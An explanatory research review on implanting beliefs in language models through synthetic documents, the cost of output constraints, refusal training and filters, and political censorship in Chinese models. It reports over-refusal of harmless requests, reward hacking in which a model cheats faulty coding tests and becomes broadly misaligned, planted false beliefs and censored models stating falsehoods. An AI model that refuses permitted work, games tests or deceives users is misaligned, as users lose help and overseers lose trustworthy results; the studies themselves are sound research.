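Whether an implanted belief survives seems to depend more on what the later data contains than on further training itself. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) tracked a model's accuracy on facts it had already learned but wasn't being trained on. Accuracy peaked at 93 per cent, then dropped by about 15 points as the model learned new facts. Without the new facts in the training data, accuracy stayed level. *Continual Memorization of Factoids in Language Models* (2024) likewise found that models forget facts learned in fine-tuning most severely when the later task resembles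 the earlier one. Training on a new product catalogue should therefore put an implanted fact at more risk than training on a letter-writing style.

Even a large drop in recall may not be permanent. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026), a model learned a set of invented biographies and was then trained only on new facts. Its recall of the old facts collapsed, then recovered without the model seeing them again, and later declined slowly. According to the researchers, learning the new facts shifts all the old representations together, which hides them without erasing them. Once the model has learned the new facts, its normalisation step, which rescales activations, undoes the shift. When the new answers were arranged differently, recall of the old facts declined steadily instead. Testing an implanted belief at only one point in later training could therefore be misleading.

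### General post-training

Some planted material survives ordinary post-training. The false comparisons that Zhang and colleagues planted in pretraining survived it, as did the leaning towards China's government that Waight and colleagues produced with news articles. In both cases, the post-training had little to do with the planted material.

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), Baines, Bostock and colleagues tested later training that did bear on the implanted belief. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns trading voyages to ships' crews. One set of documents described clerks who follow a charter of fairness rules, and another described clerks who choose the cheapest crew. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of the charter documents and then on 100 million tokens of general instruction data. Finally, they trained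 it on 8,192 sample assignments in which the fair choice was also the cheapest. When the two choices differed in later tests, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2 per cent, with cases in which the clerk broke the charter by choosing the cheaper crew. After this change, the model followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time. The 164 replacements contained fewer than 100,000 tokens in total, less than a thousandth as many as the charter documents. In conversation, though, the model could still state the rules and endorsed them about as often as before.

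The charter is a norm as well as a fact about the invented world, and training can stop a model from following a rule without removing its knowledge of the rule. A second setting is closer to factual belief. Baines and colleagues wrote documents about "Python 4", a fictitious programming language in which every line ends with two semicolons and there is a third truth value, "Perhaps". They then fine-tuned models on programs that used four of the language's eight rules. The models used those four rules more often after fine-tuning, but used the other four, which only the documents had taught, less often. The examples may have taught the models that a good program needs only the rules shown. Most of the results in both settings come from a single training run per condition.

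Reinforcement learning weakened the effect of the documents further. In a smaller model, Gemma-4-26B, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 per cent after supervised training on the ambiguous assignments, but by only 8 per cent after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. A version that reasoned in writing often considered the charter, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then picked the cheaper crew.

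OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a similar loss of influence at a larger scale. The company trained one copy of a model similar to its o4-mini on 230,000 documents, about 340 million tokens, showing AI systems behaving well. It trained another copy on documents showing them behaving badly, then gave both reasoning training in mathematics and coding. The two copies still differed on multiple-choice questions that resembled the documents, but their average scores did not differ significantly on tests that required carrying out tasks. The documents concerned how AIs behave, so the result is only weak evidence about a belief such as a baking temperature.

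Implanted material survives better when later training agrees with it. Anthropic trained models on 41 million tokens of documents about the rules they should follow, then on between 1,250 and 80,000 examples of good behavior. Models trained on both misbehaved less than models trained only on the examples, regardless of the number of examples.

### A belief that later learning ignored

The closest published test of SDF followed by reinforcement learning is in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), which studied reward hacking, or getting a high score on a task without doing what the task was for. Models that learn to do this can start behaving badly in other ways too. Saying in the training prompt that the hacking is acceptable prevents this spread, and *Shallow Beliefs* tested whether an implanted belief could do the same.

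Researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents (200 million tokens) that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model then praised reward hacking, defended it in debates and approved of its own cheating. Next, the researchers gave the model coding problems with faulty tests and rewarded it for passing them. It learned to cheat and became broadly misaligned. Its runs scored 0.37 to 0.55 on their misalignment measure, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for reward-hacking models trained without the documents.

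Another set of 19,000 documents linked reward hacking to a new trait, a preference for judging actions by their consequences. After the same reinforcement learning, the model showed that trait much more often. Jose and Stastny conclude that SDF at this scale can add an association that survives later training, but can't override one as strong as the existing link between cheating and bad character.

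The experiment shows that a belief can pass the usual tests of depth and still have little effect on what the model learns next. The researchers measured the belief before reinforcement learning, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model still approved of cheating afterwards. They used one model and one training environment, and a much larger set of documents might have worked.

### Correcting a belief on purpose

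A developer who wanted to remove the 450 °F belief would need to know how many correct recipes offset 10,000 false ones. No published study seems to give that ratio. *Targeted Insertion, Untargeted Reversal*, a small pilot by Le-Cascarino, a student on a Bluedot Impact course, is the only project that directly addresses the question. It implants claims with SDF and then tries to reverse them, but its 34 eligible questions are too few to settle the matter.

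The 164 examples that overrode the charter suggest that changing a model's behaviour can take very little data. But a correction made this quickly may not last. Mayne and colleagues used 150 answers to keep their model from asserting an invented eruption of Vesuvius. The answers lost their effect soon after the researchers dropped them, though the model was still training on the false documents.

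In *RESTOR*, Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model still has its original knowledge after learning a false belief. They took 1,051 facts about 50 famous people and trained a model on 3,000 passages containing false versions of them, with each falsehood appearing about 60 times. They then tried to undo the damage with methods that used only the false passages, so any correct answer that returned must have come from what the model already knew.

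Gradient ascent, which trains the model to make the false passages less probable, removed the falsehoods but mostly failed to restore the true answers. Negative preference optimisation, which treats the passages as examples of what not to write, restored the original answers in most cases. Recovery worked best for facts the model had been confident about before the false training. That training had therefore suppressed much of the old knowledge without erasing it. However, sixty mentions is few by SDF standards, and thousands of documents might erase more.

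### Overwriting dangerous knowledge

Some developers want implanted false beliefs to be permanent. Wang and colleagues proposed training models on false documents about hazardous subjects so that the models give wrong information to anyone trying to misuse them. In their tests, the models nearly always gave the false information, even when prompts were designed to get past their safeguards. Someone who has the weights can also train the model again, which tests the false belief harder than prompting does.

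Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, ran that test on several ways of removing knowledge, including training on incorrect answers. They split the targeted facts into groups that shared little information, such as the years of different historical events. After the removal, they retrained Llama 3 8B on four fifths of the correct facts and tested it on the remaining fifth, V. Learning when one event happened doesn't help a model guess the year of another, so correct answers on V had to come from knowledge still in the weights. They calculated

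recovery rate = accuracy on V after removal and retraining / accuracy on V after retraining alone.

For knowledge from pretraining, the rate was at least 88 per cent with every method, as long as the removal had not badly damaged the model's other knowledge. Most of the information had stayed in the weights. Training on incorrect answers also lowered accuracy the least before the retraining.

That method gave the model several different wrong answers to each question, whereas SDF repeats one consistent story. Consistent errors influenced Krestnikov's small models far more than random ones did, so SDF may make the truth harder to recover. It is uncertain whether a belief implanted with SDF would survive the same retraining, and Roger doubted that those in the 2025 study would.

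Retraining may not need correct facts to restore erased knowledge. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) found that small networks could recover it after training on unrelated material. The weights consistently moved back along the direction in which the erasure had pushed them, more than random drift would explain. Ji and colleagues predict this kind of return, though these networks are far simpler than a language model.

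Deeb and Roger also removed made-up birthdays that the model had learned only through fine-tuning. Their results suggest that facts learned this way are easier to remove thoroughly than facts learned in pretraining. An implanted belief may therefore be easier to erase completely than the true one it replaced.

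## What do constraints on output cost in answer quality?

A developer who can't change what a model believes, or doesn't want to, can still limit what it says. The loss in quality depends heavily on the method. Requiring a fixed format has made some models lose more than a third of their correct answers on hard problems, while others lost none. Refusal training has made a reasoning model much worse at mathematics and science, while the newest separate filters block only about one request in 2,000. Many of the largest losses come from methods that cut short the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

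### Blocking tokens

At each step, constrained decoding sets the probability of every blocked token to zero, then scales up the others so that they add up to 1 again:

q(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) = p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) · m(x₁, …, xₜ) / Σᵥ p(v | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) · m(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, v).

Here p is the model's own probability, and m is 1 if the text so far can still be completed as a permitted answer and 0 if it can't. The permitted answers might be those that avoid the number 350, or those written in JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data in labelled fields. Developers often define the permitted answers with a grammar, a set of rules for building valid strings.

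The finished answer always satisfies the rule, but the mask can change which permitted answers the model is most likely to give. Suppose a model starts its answer with token A 90 per cent of the time and with token B 10 per cent of the time. Without the mask, it would go on to a permitted ending only 1 per cent of the time after A, but 90 per cent of the time after B. Both tokens can lead to a permitted answer, so the mask blocks neither, and the model still starts with A 90 per cent of the time. The mask then forces it into an ending that would otherwise have been very unlikely.

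The model's own distribution over permitted answers is

p(x | permitted) = p(x) / Σ p(y),

where the sum runs over all permitted answers y. Without a mask, the model would produce the permitted A answer with probability 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and the permitted B answer with probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The A answer's share is therefore 0.009/0.099, or about 9 per cent. Masking returns it ten times as often.

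The difference arises because masking rescales the probabilities at every step. When the mask leaves only 1 per cent of the probability after A, rescaling multiplies the A answer's probability by 100, but the B answer's by only 1.1. Masking thus favours answers that the model was unlikely to continue with allowed tokens.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far a method departs from the unconstrained model. It is the average of log₂(q(x)/p(x)) over the answers the method produces, where q(x) is the method's probability of giving answer x and p(x) is the unconstrained model's. For the model's own distribution over permitted answers, the divergence is log₂(1/0.099), or 3.3 bits, and no method that always obeys the rule can have a lower one. For masking, it is 6.0 bits, so in this example the rule itself accounts for a little over half of masking's departure from the model, and the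 way masking enforces the rule accounts for the rest. The divergence doesn't measure quality, though, since an unlikely answer may be just as good.

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, observed the distortion in Mixtral 8x7B, an open model. They asked it for a string of zeros and ones ending in 1, which it produced about 90 per cent of the time. When they used masking to impose a grammar that allowed only 00000 and every five-digit string starting with 1, the share ending in 1 fell to 30 per cent. Under this grammar, whenever the model started with 0, it could only finish with 00000. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) works through the same grammar for a model that gives both digits equal probability. Each of the 17 permitted strings should appear one time in 17, but masking produces 00000 half the time.

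To correct this, each token's probability needs a weight c, the probability that the model would reach a permitted answer from there without help:

p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, permitted) ∝ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) · c(x₁, …, xₜ).

In the example, c is 0.01 after A and 0.9 after B, and masking in effect treats both as 1. Park and colleagues call sampling with the correct weights grammar-aligned decoding. Computing c exactly would mean adding up the probabilities of all possible continuations, which is impractical, so their algorithm estimates it. The algorithm starts as ordinary masking and lowers its estimate of c after each answer, using the probability that the mask removed while that answer was generated. If the permitted ending is a single token, one answer starting with A would lower the estimate of c(A) to 0.01, and the chance of starting with A would drop from 90 to about 8 per cent. An answer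 starting with B would then bring that chance to the correct 9 per cent.

The algorithm improves only after answering the same prompt several times, but a chatbot usually writes one answer. A simpler way to get the correct distribution is to let the model write freely and discard every answer that breaks the rule. That would take about ten attempts per permitted answer in the example, and far more under a strict grammar. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) proposes a different sampling method for the same correction. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the model with the mask on and rewards it for the quality of the whole answer, so it can learn to avoid first tokens that lead to a bad ending.

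The same thing can happen when an operator blocks a fact. Suppose a model has already written "The usual temperature for a sponge cake is" when the mask removes "350". The model has to continue with some other number, even if it assigns a higher probability to a sentence that gives no temperature.

### The dispute over required formats

Much of the evidence on masks concerns formats, because programs that use a model's answers need them in a predictable form. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reported that reasoning generally got worse as format restrictions became stricter, even though JSON can hold any text and so shouldn't stop a model from reasoning. The study tested five models of the time and compared free text with three ways of getting structured answers: the JSON mode of commercial services, an instruction to use a format such as JSON or XML, and a free answer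 that the model converted afterwards.

On school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 76 per cent in free text and 75 per cent when told to use JSON. When the prompt also specified which fields the JSON should contain, the score fell to 49 per cent. On classification tasks, constraints often improved scores. Gemini 1.5 Flash got much better at picking a diagnosis from a list of 49 diseases when JSON mode was on, perhaps because the restriction kept it to the available options.

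Better software or prompts could prevent some of the losses. When asked for the last letter of each of several words, GPT-3.5 in JSON mode always put the answer field before the reason field. Because a model generates text in order, it gave its answer before doing any reasoning. Claude 3 Haiku's mathematics score fell from 87 to 23 per cent with specified JSON fields, but Tam and colleagues list 60 per cent of its JSON answers to these problems as impossible to parse. Much of the drop may therefore reflect broken formatting.

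In November 2024, Kurt published a rebuttal, *Say What You Mean*, on the blog of .txt, a company that sells software for structured output. Kurt points out that the study used different prompts for free and structured answers, and that one of the structured prompts told the model to use "the tool" without naming any tool or mentioning JSON. Kurt reran Llama 3 8B on three reasoning tasks with a prompt that showed the required fields, with the reasoning first. Structured answers now scored slightly higher than free ones on all three tasks: 78 against 77 per cent in mathematics, 77 against 73 on the letters task, and 44 against 41 on keeping track of shuffled objects.

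The letter task has 150 questions, so its four-point gain is six questions, too few to show that structure helps. The rerun is much better evidence against a large loss, since the same model's JSON mode scored below 10 per cent on that task in the original study. *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, a blog post by someone outside both groups, accepts that the 2024 study had major flaws but argues that structuring answers can still make them worse.

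Other early results also favoured structure. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) found in *JSONSchemaBench* that constrained decoding improved accuracy by up to 4 per cent, even on school mathematics. Tam and colleagues themselves got mixed results from GPT-4o-mini with OpenAI's newer service, which guarantees that an answer fits a given set of fields. With the service, the model scored lower than in free text on mathematics (92 per cent against 95) but higher on the letter task.

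### Tests on newer models

Asking for a format in the prompt can lower accuracy, perhaps by changing how the model approaches the task, and so can enforcing the format with a mask. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separated these effects by running the same prompts with and without a mask. It tested ten models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles, in four formats. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) made the same comparison with JSON on 200 school mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

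| Study and model | Free text | Format requested | Format requested and enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, average of six open models | 61.5 | 57.3 | 55.7 |
| Verma, Qwen3-8B | 90.9 | 95.1 | 93.9 |
| Verma, gpt-oss-20b | 73.8 | 79.5 | 75.1 |
| Verma, Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9 | 80.5 | 55.2 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that most of the loss in answer quality comes from asking the model for structured output. Structure made a statistically significant difference in 39 combinations of model, task and format, and in 36 of them the request alone was enough to cause one. Verma concludes that most of the loss comes from the token mask that enforces the structure, mainly because Llama 3.1 8B lost 25 points when the mask was applied.

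The studies probably disagree partly because their questions differed in difficulty. Both tested Qwen3-8B. Asking for JSON helped it slightly on Verma's school problems but lowered its score by 9 points on competition mathematics, where the mask lowered it by another 6 or 7. The choice of models also matters, since Lee and colleagues didn't test Llama 3.1 8B. They did find an even worse effect from a mask in OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 nano, which lost 3 points in mathematics when asked for XML and 59 when the software enforced it. Under the mask, it filled the answer field with phrases about how it would solve the problem and never solved it. JSON caused no such collapse, and the researchers suspect that OpenAI had trained the model to produce structured answers only in JSON.

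When Lee and colleagues only asked for a format, three newer commercial models (GPT-5.4 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast) did no worse on average. *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) shows that this depends on how much the format requires. Fan's JSON format took 1,774 characters to describe and had separate fields for the known values, the approach, each step and a check of each step. On the hardest problems of a competition mathematics set, Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 89 per cent in free text to 52 per cent in this format. When the format had a single field for reasoning, the model did as well as in free text.

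Most of Haiku's loss came from a limit on length. The detailed format used so many tokens that 49 per cent of the answers hit Fan's limit of 2,048 and were cut off. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, Haiku scored 84 per cent. GPT-4o-mini, however, lost 28 points though none of its answers were cut off, and a higher limit barely helped. Fan attributes this to competition between solving the problem and keeping track of the format. GPT-4o-mini lost only 9 points when the prompt asked for the same details in ordinary prose, so the length of the instructions can't explain most of the loss.

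Stronger models lose less accuracy, but they may still lose some. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 89 per cent with or without JSON. In a later rerun with the detailed format, it scored only 60 and 63 per cent, while its other scores held steady. Fan blames a change in Anthropic's service, which an outsider can't check. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96 to 91 per cent on a harder competition, but that difference is seven problems out of 133 and could be chance. Fan tested requests for a format and the commercial services' own output modes, but did not test strict masking of individual tokens.

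*Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026), which tests whether models can produce correct structured data, also found that the effect of masks differs sharply between models. When the software enforced JSON, one weak model rose from 0 to 75 per cent correct, while Hermes 4 405B, a far larger model, fell from 92.5 to 35 per cent on its first attempt.

A mask guarantees only the form of an answer. Many companies use structured answers to let a model operate other software, such as entering an appointment in a calendar. In such a task, *The Constraint Tax* (2026) found that every answer from a small model had the right form with or without strict enforcement, but enforcement lowered the share that would have done the right thing by 43.5 percentage points. Checking only the form would not have revealed this loss. Verma found no such loss in a similar test. A mask raised the share of Qwen3-8B's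 calls to software that were valid from 84.5 to 100 per cent, and the share that were correct from 52 to 57.5 per cent. It didn't change the number of correct calls from two other models whose calls were already valid.

The most reliable remedy is to let the model finish reasoning before the format applies. When Lee and colleagues had the open models answer freely and then convert the answer to the required format, accuracy rose significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and fell in two. This two-step method roughly doubles the number of tokens. Letting a model reason in a hidden scratchpad first helped about as often but lowered accuracy in 11 comparisons. *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) gets a similar effect in one pass by turning on the mask that enforces the format only after the model writes a particular trigger.

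Speed is no longer a strong argument against masks. In Verma's tests, masks reduced tokens per second by 5 to 21 per cent. Geng and colleagues found that a mask can even make generation faster, because the software can fill in the next token when the grammar allows only one.

### Banning ordinary words

Operators also tell models which words or phrases to avoid. *One Token Away from Collapse* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) found that even trivial bans of this kind made answers less thorough. The researchers put 40 questions to seven models and added a restriction to the prompt, such as not to use commas, bullet points or the word "the". They did not use a mask to enforce it. A second model compared each answer with an unrestricted one and rated how thoroughly both covered the subject. The restricted answers scored between 14 and 48 per cent lower, depending on the model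 and the judge.

Shorter answers aren't always worse, so the researchers also listed the factual claims in some unrestricted answers and found that only half of them also appeared in the restricted ones. Ten human raters, who didn't know which answer was which, found a similar loss of content. Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights lost more than its 8-billion version, and GPT-4o-mini lost 31 per cent.

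The models were capable of better answers under these constraints. When they first answered freely and then rewrote the answer without commas or "the", they kept between 59 and 96 per cent of the original length, compared with 13 to 52 per cent when the ban was in the prompt from the start. A probe on the activations also predicted much of the variation in length before the model wrote its first token. The restriction therefore seems to make the model plan a shorter answer. Models without post-training showed no consistent loss, which suggests that post-training makes thoroughness depend on a particular style of writing.

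More realistic instructions had similar effects. Telling models to leave out the friendly opening, keep to a corporate tone or add legal hedges made answers 22 to 34 per cent less thorough on average. A company might not notice, because the measured drop was only 3.5 per cent when a judge rated each answer by itself, compared with 23 per cent when answers were compared side by side. All seven models are small or fairly old by late-2026 standards, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on the strongest current models.

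### Refusal training

Because refusal training changes the weights, it can affect answers to questions that no rule forbids. OpenAI reported an early version of this effect when it turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. People preferred InstructGPT's answers, but it did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) calls this decline an alignment tax.

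The team reduced the tax by continuing to train on ordinary text at the same time. The training maximised

average of [reward − β · log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))] + γ · average of log π(z),

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the model before this stage, y is an answer to prompt x, and z is a piece of pretraining text. The term with β penalises answers that the earlier model would have found unlikely. The term with γ rewards the model for still predicting ordinary text well. Adding this last term shrank the losses on all the affected tests, though it didn't remove all of them. This training covered helpfulness as well as safety, so the result doesn't isolate the cost of refusals.

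In *Safety Tax* (2025), Huang, Hu and colleagues measured this loss of answer quality more directly in models trained to reason at length. They fine-tuned such a model on safe replies to harmful requests, using either replies with full written reasoning or brief refusals with almost none. Average accuracy on mathematics and science tests fell by about 7 points with the full reasoning and about 31 with the brief refusals. The brief refusals were better at preventing harmful answers, but they apparently also taught the model to cut its reasoning short. Adding safety examples only at the end of training, and writing them carelessly, can therefore undo much of the benefit of reasoning training.

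The more visible loss in answer quality is over-refusal, when a model declines a harmless request because it resembles a forbidden one. XSTest, a test set by Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), includes 250 harmless prompts with alarming words, such as "How do I kill a Python process?", which is about stopping a computer program. Meta's Llama 2 refused 38 per cent of them outright with its original system prompt, and far fewer without it. In *OR-Bench* (2024), which has 80,000 such prompts, Cui, Chiang and colleagues found that models that refused a larger share of harmful requests also tended to refuse a larger share of harmless ones, with a rank correlation close to 0.9.

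Developers have since reduced the problem, at least on ordinary requests. In the system card for Claude 4, published in May 2025, Anthropic reported that its models refused less than half a per cent of the harmless requests in its test. Anthropic chose the requests, and not all of them were designed to look dangerous, so the figure isn't comparable with Llama 2's.

Until GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI trained its models to judge a request and then either answer it fully or refuse. That works badly when the same question could come from a student or from someone planning harm, because the model has to guess which. The new method, which OpenAI calls safe completions, scores the reply instead. It penalises replies that break the safety policy, more heavily for serious breaches, and rewards other replies for being helpful. A model asked how a toxic gas forms can explain which cleaning products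 not to mix and leave out anything that would help someone produce the gas in quantity. OpenAI reports that this made its models safer and more helpful, especially on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses. However, users may not realise that a partial answer has left something out.

### Filters around the model

A separate filter does not change the quality of the answers it lets through, but it blocks some harmless requests and uses computing power.

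In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic tested filters on a language model's inputs and outputs. The filters are themselves language models, which Anthropic trained on examples of permitted and forbidden content machine-generated from a written list of rules. One checks the user's message and another checks the answer as the model writes it. On real traffic, the filters raised the share of refused requests by 0.38 percentage points, and they increased the cost of running the model by 23.7 per cent.

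The successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026), refuses 0.05 per cent of real traffic and adds only about 1 per cent to the computing cost. For every million requests, that is about 500 refusals instead of 3,800. Most of the saving comes from filtering in two stages. A cheap check, which includes a probe on activations that the model has computed anyway, looks at every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a more expensive filter. If the cheap check costs c₁ per exchange, the expensive one costs c₂, and a fraction f of exchanges goes on to the second stage, the average cost is

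c₁ + f · c₂.

If, to use invented figures, c₁ is 0.5 per cent, c₂ is 25 per cent and f is 2 per cent, the total is 1 per cent. The second stage also reduces false alarms, since it can clear a request that the first stage flagged as suspicious.

Both systems cover a narrow range of subjects, mainly weapons that can cause mass casualties, which few ordinary users ask about. A filter for a broader or vaguer category would receive far more borderline requests and might refuse many more.

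### Which costs are unavoidable

A format doesn't rule out any facts or arguments, so in principle it needn't lower accuracy. The losses come from putting the answer before the reasoning, allowing too few tokens, or requiring a format the model hasn't learned. Banning commas doesn't rule out any content either, and Llama 3.1 8B's answers kept 96 per cent of their length when it wrote them first and then removed the commas and the word "the". The 31-point loss in Huang and colleagues' reasoning model is also largely due to the method, since safety examples with full reasoning led to a loss of about 7 points.

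Some loss remains however well a developer designs the limit. A user who needs a baking temperature gets a worse answer if the model may not give it, whether a mask, a refusal or a filter withholds it. A rule can also force a model into answers to which it assigns low probability, and grammar-aligned decoding reduces only the extra distortion that masking adds. Harmless and harmful requests sometimes use the same words, so any rule that blocks every harmful request will also block some harmless ones. How many it blocks depends on where the developer sets the limit, and a politically motivated limit may block some everyday questions.

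## What happens to answers when a model must keep to a political line?

Answers on the restricted subjects get worse, because models refuse, leave out central facts or state falsehoods. A political line is also hard to confine to openly political questions, since politics comes up in questions about share prices, holidays and history. Whether it also harms work unrelated to politics is less certain. The best-known evidence is a single company's test, in which a Chinese model wrote less secure computer code when its instructions mentioned Tibet.

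Most of the evidence comes from products in use. Researchers can measure the answers, but they usually have to infer what caused them, because developers don't release two copies of a model that differ only in the political line.

### What China requires of developers

China's Interim Measures for generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. They require services to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. A company whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithms before release. It must also ensure that its training data is lawful, screen its models' output and retrain the models to prevent illegal content.

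The country's internet regulator checks compliance and can punish companies. In its report on a campaign from April to July 2025, it noted that the developer BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that other companies had become better at blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content.

### Refusals, omissions and errors

Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (*PNAS Nexus*, 2026), asked four Chinese models and five others 145 questions about Chinese politics, generally in 100 separate conversations each. They took the questions from events that the government had censored on social media, reports by Human Rights Watch, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. Most of the models date from 2023, but the study also covers DeepSeek and GPT-4o as they were in 2025.

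When Pan and Xu asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek about 36, Ernie Bot 32 and ChatGLM 10. The versions of GPT and Llama 2 refused at most 2.8 per cent of the time. The Chinese models also gave shorter answers on average, even excluding refusals.

Accuracy varied more. About 22 per cent of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, meaning they lacked the key parts of a correct answer, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the GPT models. BaiChuan and ChatGLM were at about 8 per cent, within the GPT range. But BaiChuan refused most questions, so its figure may mainly reflect answers to safer ones.

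Some of the inaccurate responses disputed the question. Asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, one Chinese model replied that no official information in China identified him as an activist. Other responses left out the main point. An answer about internet censorship, for example, never mentioned the Great Firewall, China's system for blocking foreign websites. Others were made up, as when one model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. That may have been an ordinary mistake by a model with little about Liu in its training data, since censorship also removes text from the web before developers can collect it.

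Pan and Xu tested two other explanations for the refusals. If Chinese training text were the whole cause, a model should refuse much less in English. Refusals did fall in English, but by far less than the gap between Chinese and other models. If the Chinese models were simply less capable or more cautious, they should also have done badly on the 30 less sensitive questions, but the gap on those was much smaller. The version of ChatGLM they tested, which refused least of the four, came out before the rules took effect, but its academic origins could explain its low refusal rate just as well. Pan and Xu conclude that regulation may be an important factor and caution that their study can't establish it as the cause.

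In a more controlled test, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, gave ten models political requests that differed only in whether they were set in China, a foreign democracy or an invented country. The Chinese models refused substantially more often when the setting was China. They were also more likely to refuse to help with organising people than with expressing an opinion, even when the proposed gathering was peaceful and supported the government. Political scientists have found the same pattern in China's social media censorship, which tolerates much criticism but suppresses posts that could lead people to gather.

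The models were cruder than the human censors, however. They also refused some criticism that didn't involve organising, although they could tell criticism from organising when asked. Liu and colleagues had expected companies to make their models refuse broadly, because a company risks punishment if its model answers too freely and risks little if it refuses too often. Their experiments show which requests models refuse, but not whether regulation, training data or developers' choices caused the pattern. The overall difference between Chinese and American models also depended on which models the study included.

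*InfoOps Bench* (2026) measured how often nineteen models complied with requests involving harmless political claims and requests involving claims critical of China. The critical claims all came from the kind of material that Western news media and human rights groups publish. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96 per cent of the harmless requests and 18 per cent of the critical ones, but for ten of the nineteen models the drop was under 10 percentage points. Claude Opus 5 complied more often with the critical requests (83 per cent) than with the harmless ones (70 per cent), which suggests general caution about politics rather than a special rule for China.

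Political limits rarely affect ordinary work, but users can't easily predict when they will. In *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026), eight Chinese models made 23,736 attempts at purely financial questions and refused 18 times, or 0.08 per cent. Fifteen of those refusals came from three DeepSeek models that all declined the same five questions about Kweichow Moutai, a state-owned company whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for advice on visiting a section of the Great Wall, it also refused, possibly because a nearby inscription praises Mao Zedong.

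*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, also refused questions about political figures very often when asked in Russian. Some of those refusals only stated that the model had no information about the person. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* used a classifier that distinguishes sanitised from unsanitised Chinese text with 91 per cent accuracy, and found signs of censorship in every model it evaluated. In August 2026, Fortune discussed new research on this bias in American models and noted that the research doesn't show deliberate manipulation by Beijing. State media in the training data, which Waight and colleagues documented, could produce much the same answers without anyone imposing a political line.

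### In the weights or in a filter?

A restriction in a model's weights stays in every copy of the model, including those that foreign companies build into their products, while a filter that a company runs on its own servers affects only people who use those servers. If the model is open, researchers can tell the two apart by running the weights on their own computers, where any censorship that remains must come from the weights.

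Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, collected 10,030 English questions that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 censored and that three American models did not treat as harmful. R1 responded to 97 per cent of them with a stock statement in favour of China rather than a refusal. For example, it answered a question about the history of Taiwan's independence movement by saying that Taiwan has always been part of China. Whether it refused or gave a stock statement, it skipped the written reasoning that it normally produces before answering.

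The team kept only questions that R1 had censored, so this collection can't show how common the censorship is. They wrote 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive subjects to measure that. R1 censored all 30 questions on 66 of the subjects.

Other models gave very different results on the same 10,030 questions. DeepSeek-V3, the general model that contributed to R1's training, censored 13 per cent of them. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, clearly refused only 13 questions when the researchers ran it themselves, but it was much stricter on Alibaba's own website. Alibaba seems to have put most of its restrictions outside the model, while DeepSeek trained many of them into R1 itself. A test of a Chinese model therefore needs to specify where the model was running. The financial study reaches the same conclusion, because a company that resells access to a model may leave out the developer's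 filter.

Studies disagree about how censored the smaller models are that DeepSeek made by training existing models on R1's answers. Naseh and colleagues found censorship in at most 0.3 per cent of these models' answers. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, searched for topics that the 70-billion-weight version would refuse, and found a wide range that are sensitive to the Communist Party. The results may differ because of how each team started the model's answer. R1's censored answers usually lack reasoning, so software that makes the model begin by reasoning could make the same weights look uncensored. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

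R1 behaves as if it had learned when to recite the official line without coming to believe it. When Naseh's team got it to reason first, it gave full answers to 98 per cent of the questions it had censored. It also translated and summarised sensitive articles without any sign of censorship. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) examined R1's replies on the 99 topics with the most articles in a collection of texts censored on the Chinese internet. In nearly every case, R1's reasoning contained more words related to the question than its final answer did. By the working definition of belief used here, a model that states one thing in direct answers and another in its reasoning and translations doesn't believe the official line to any great extent, so the restriction is an output constraint, even though it is stored in the weights.

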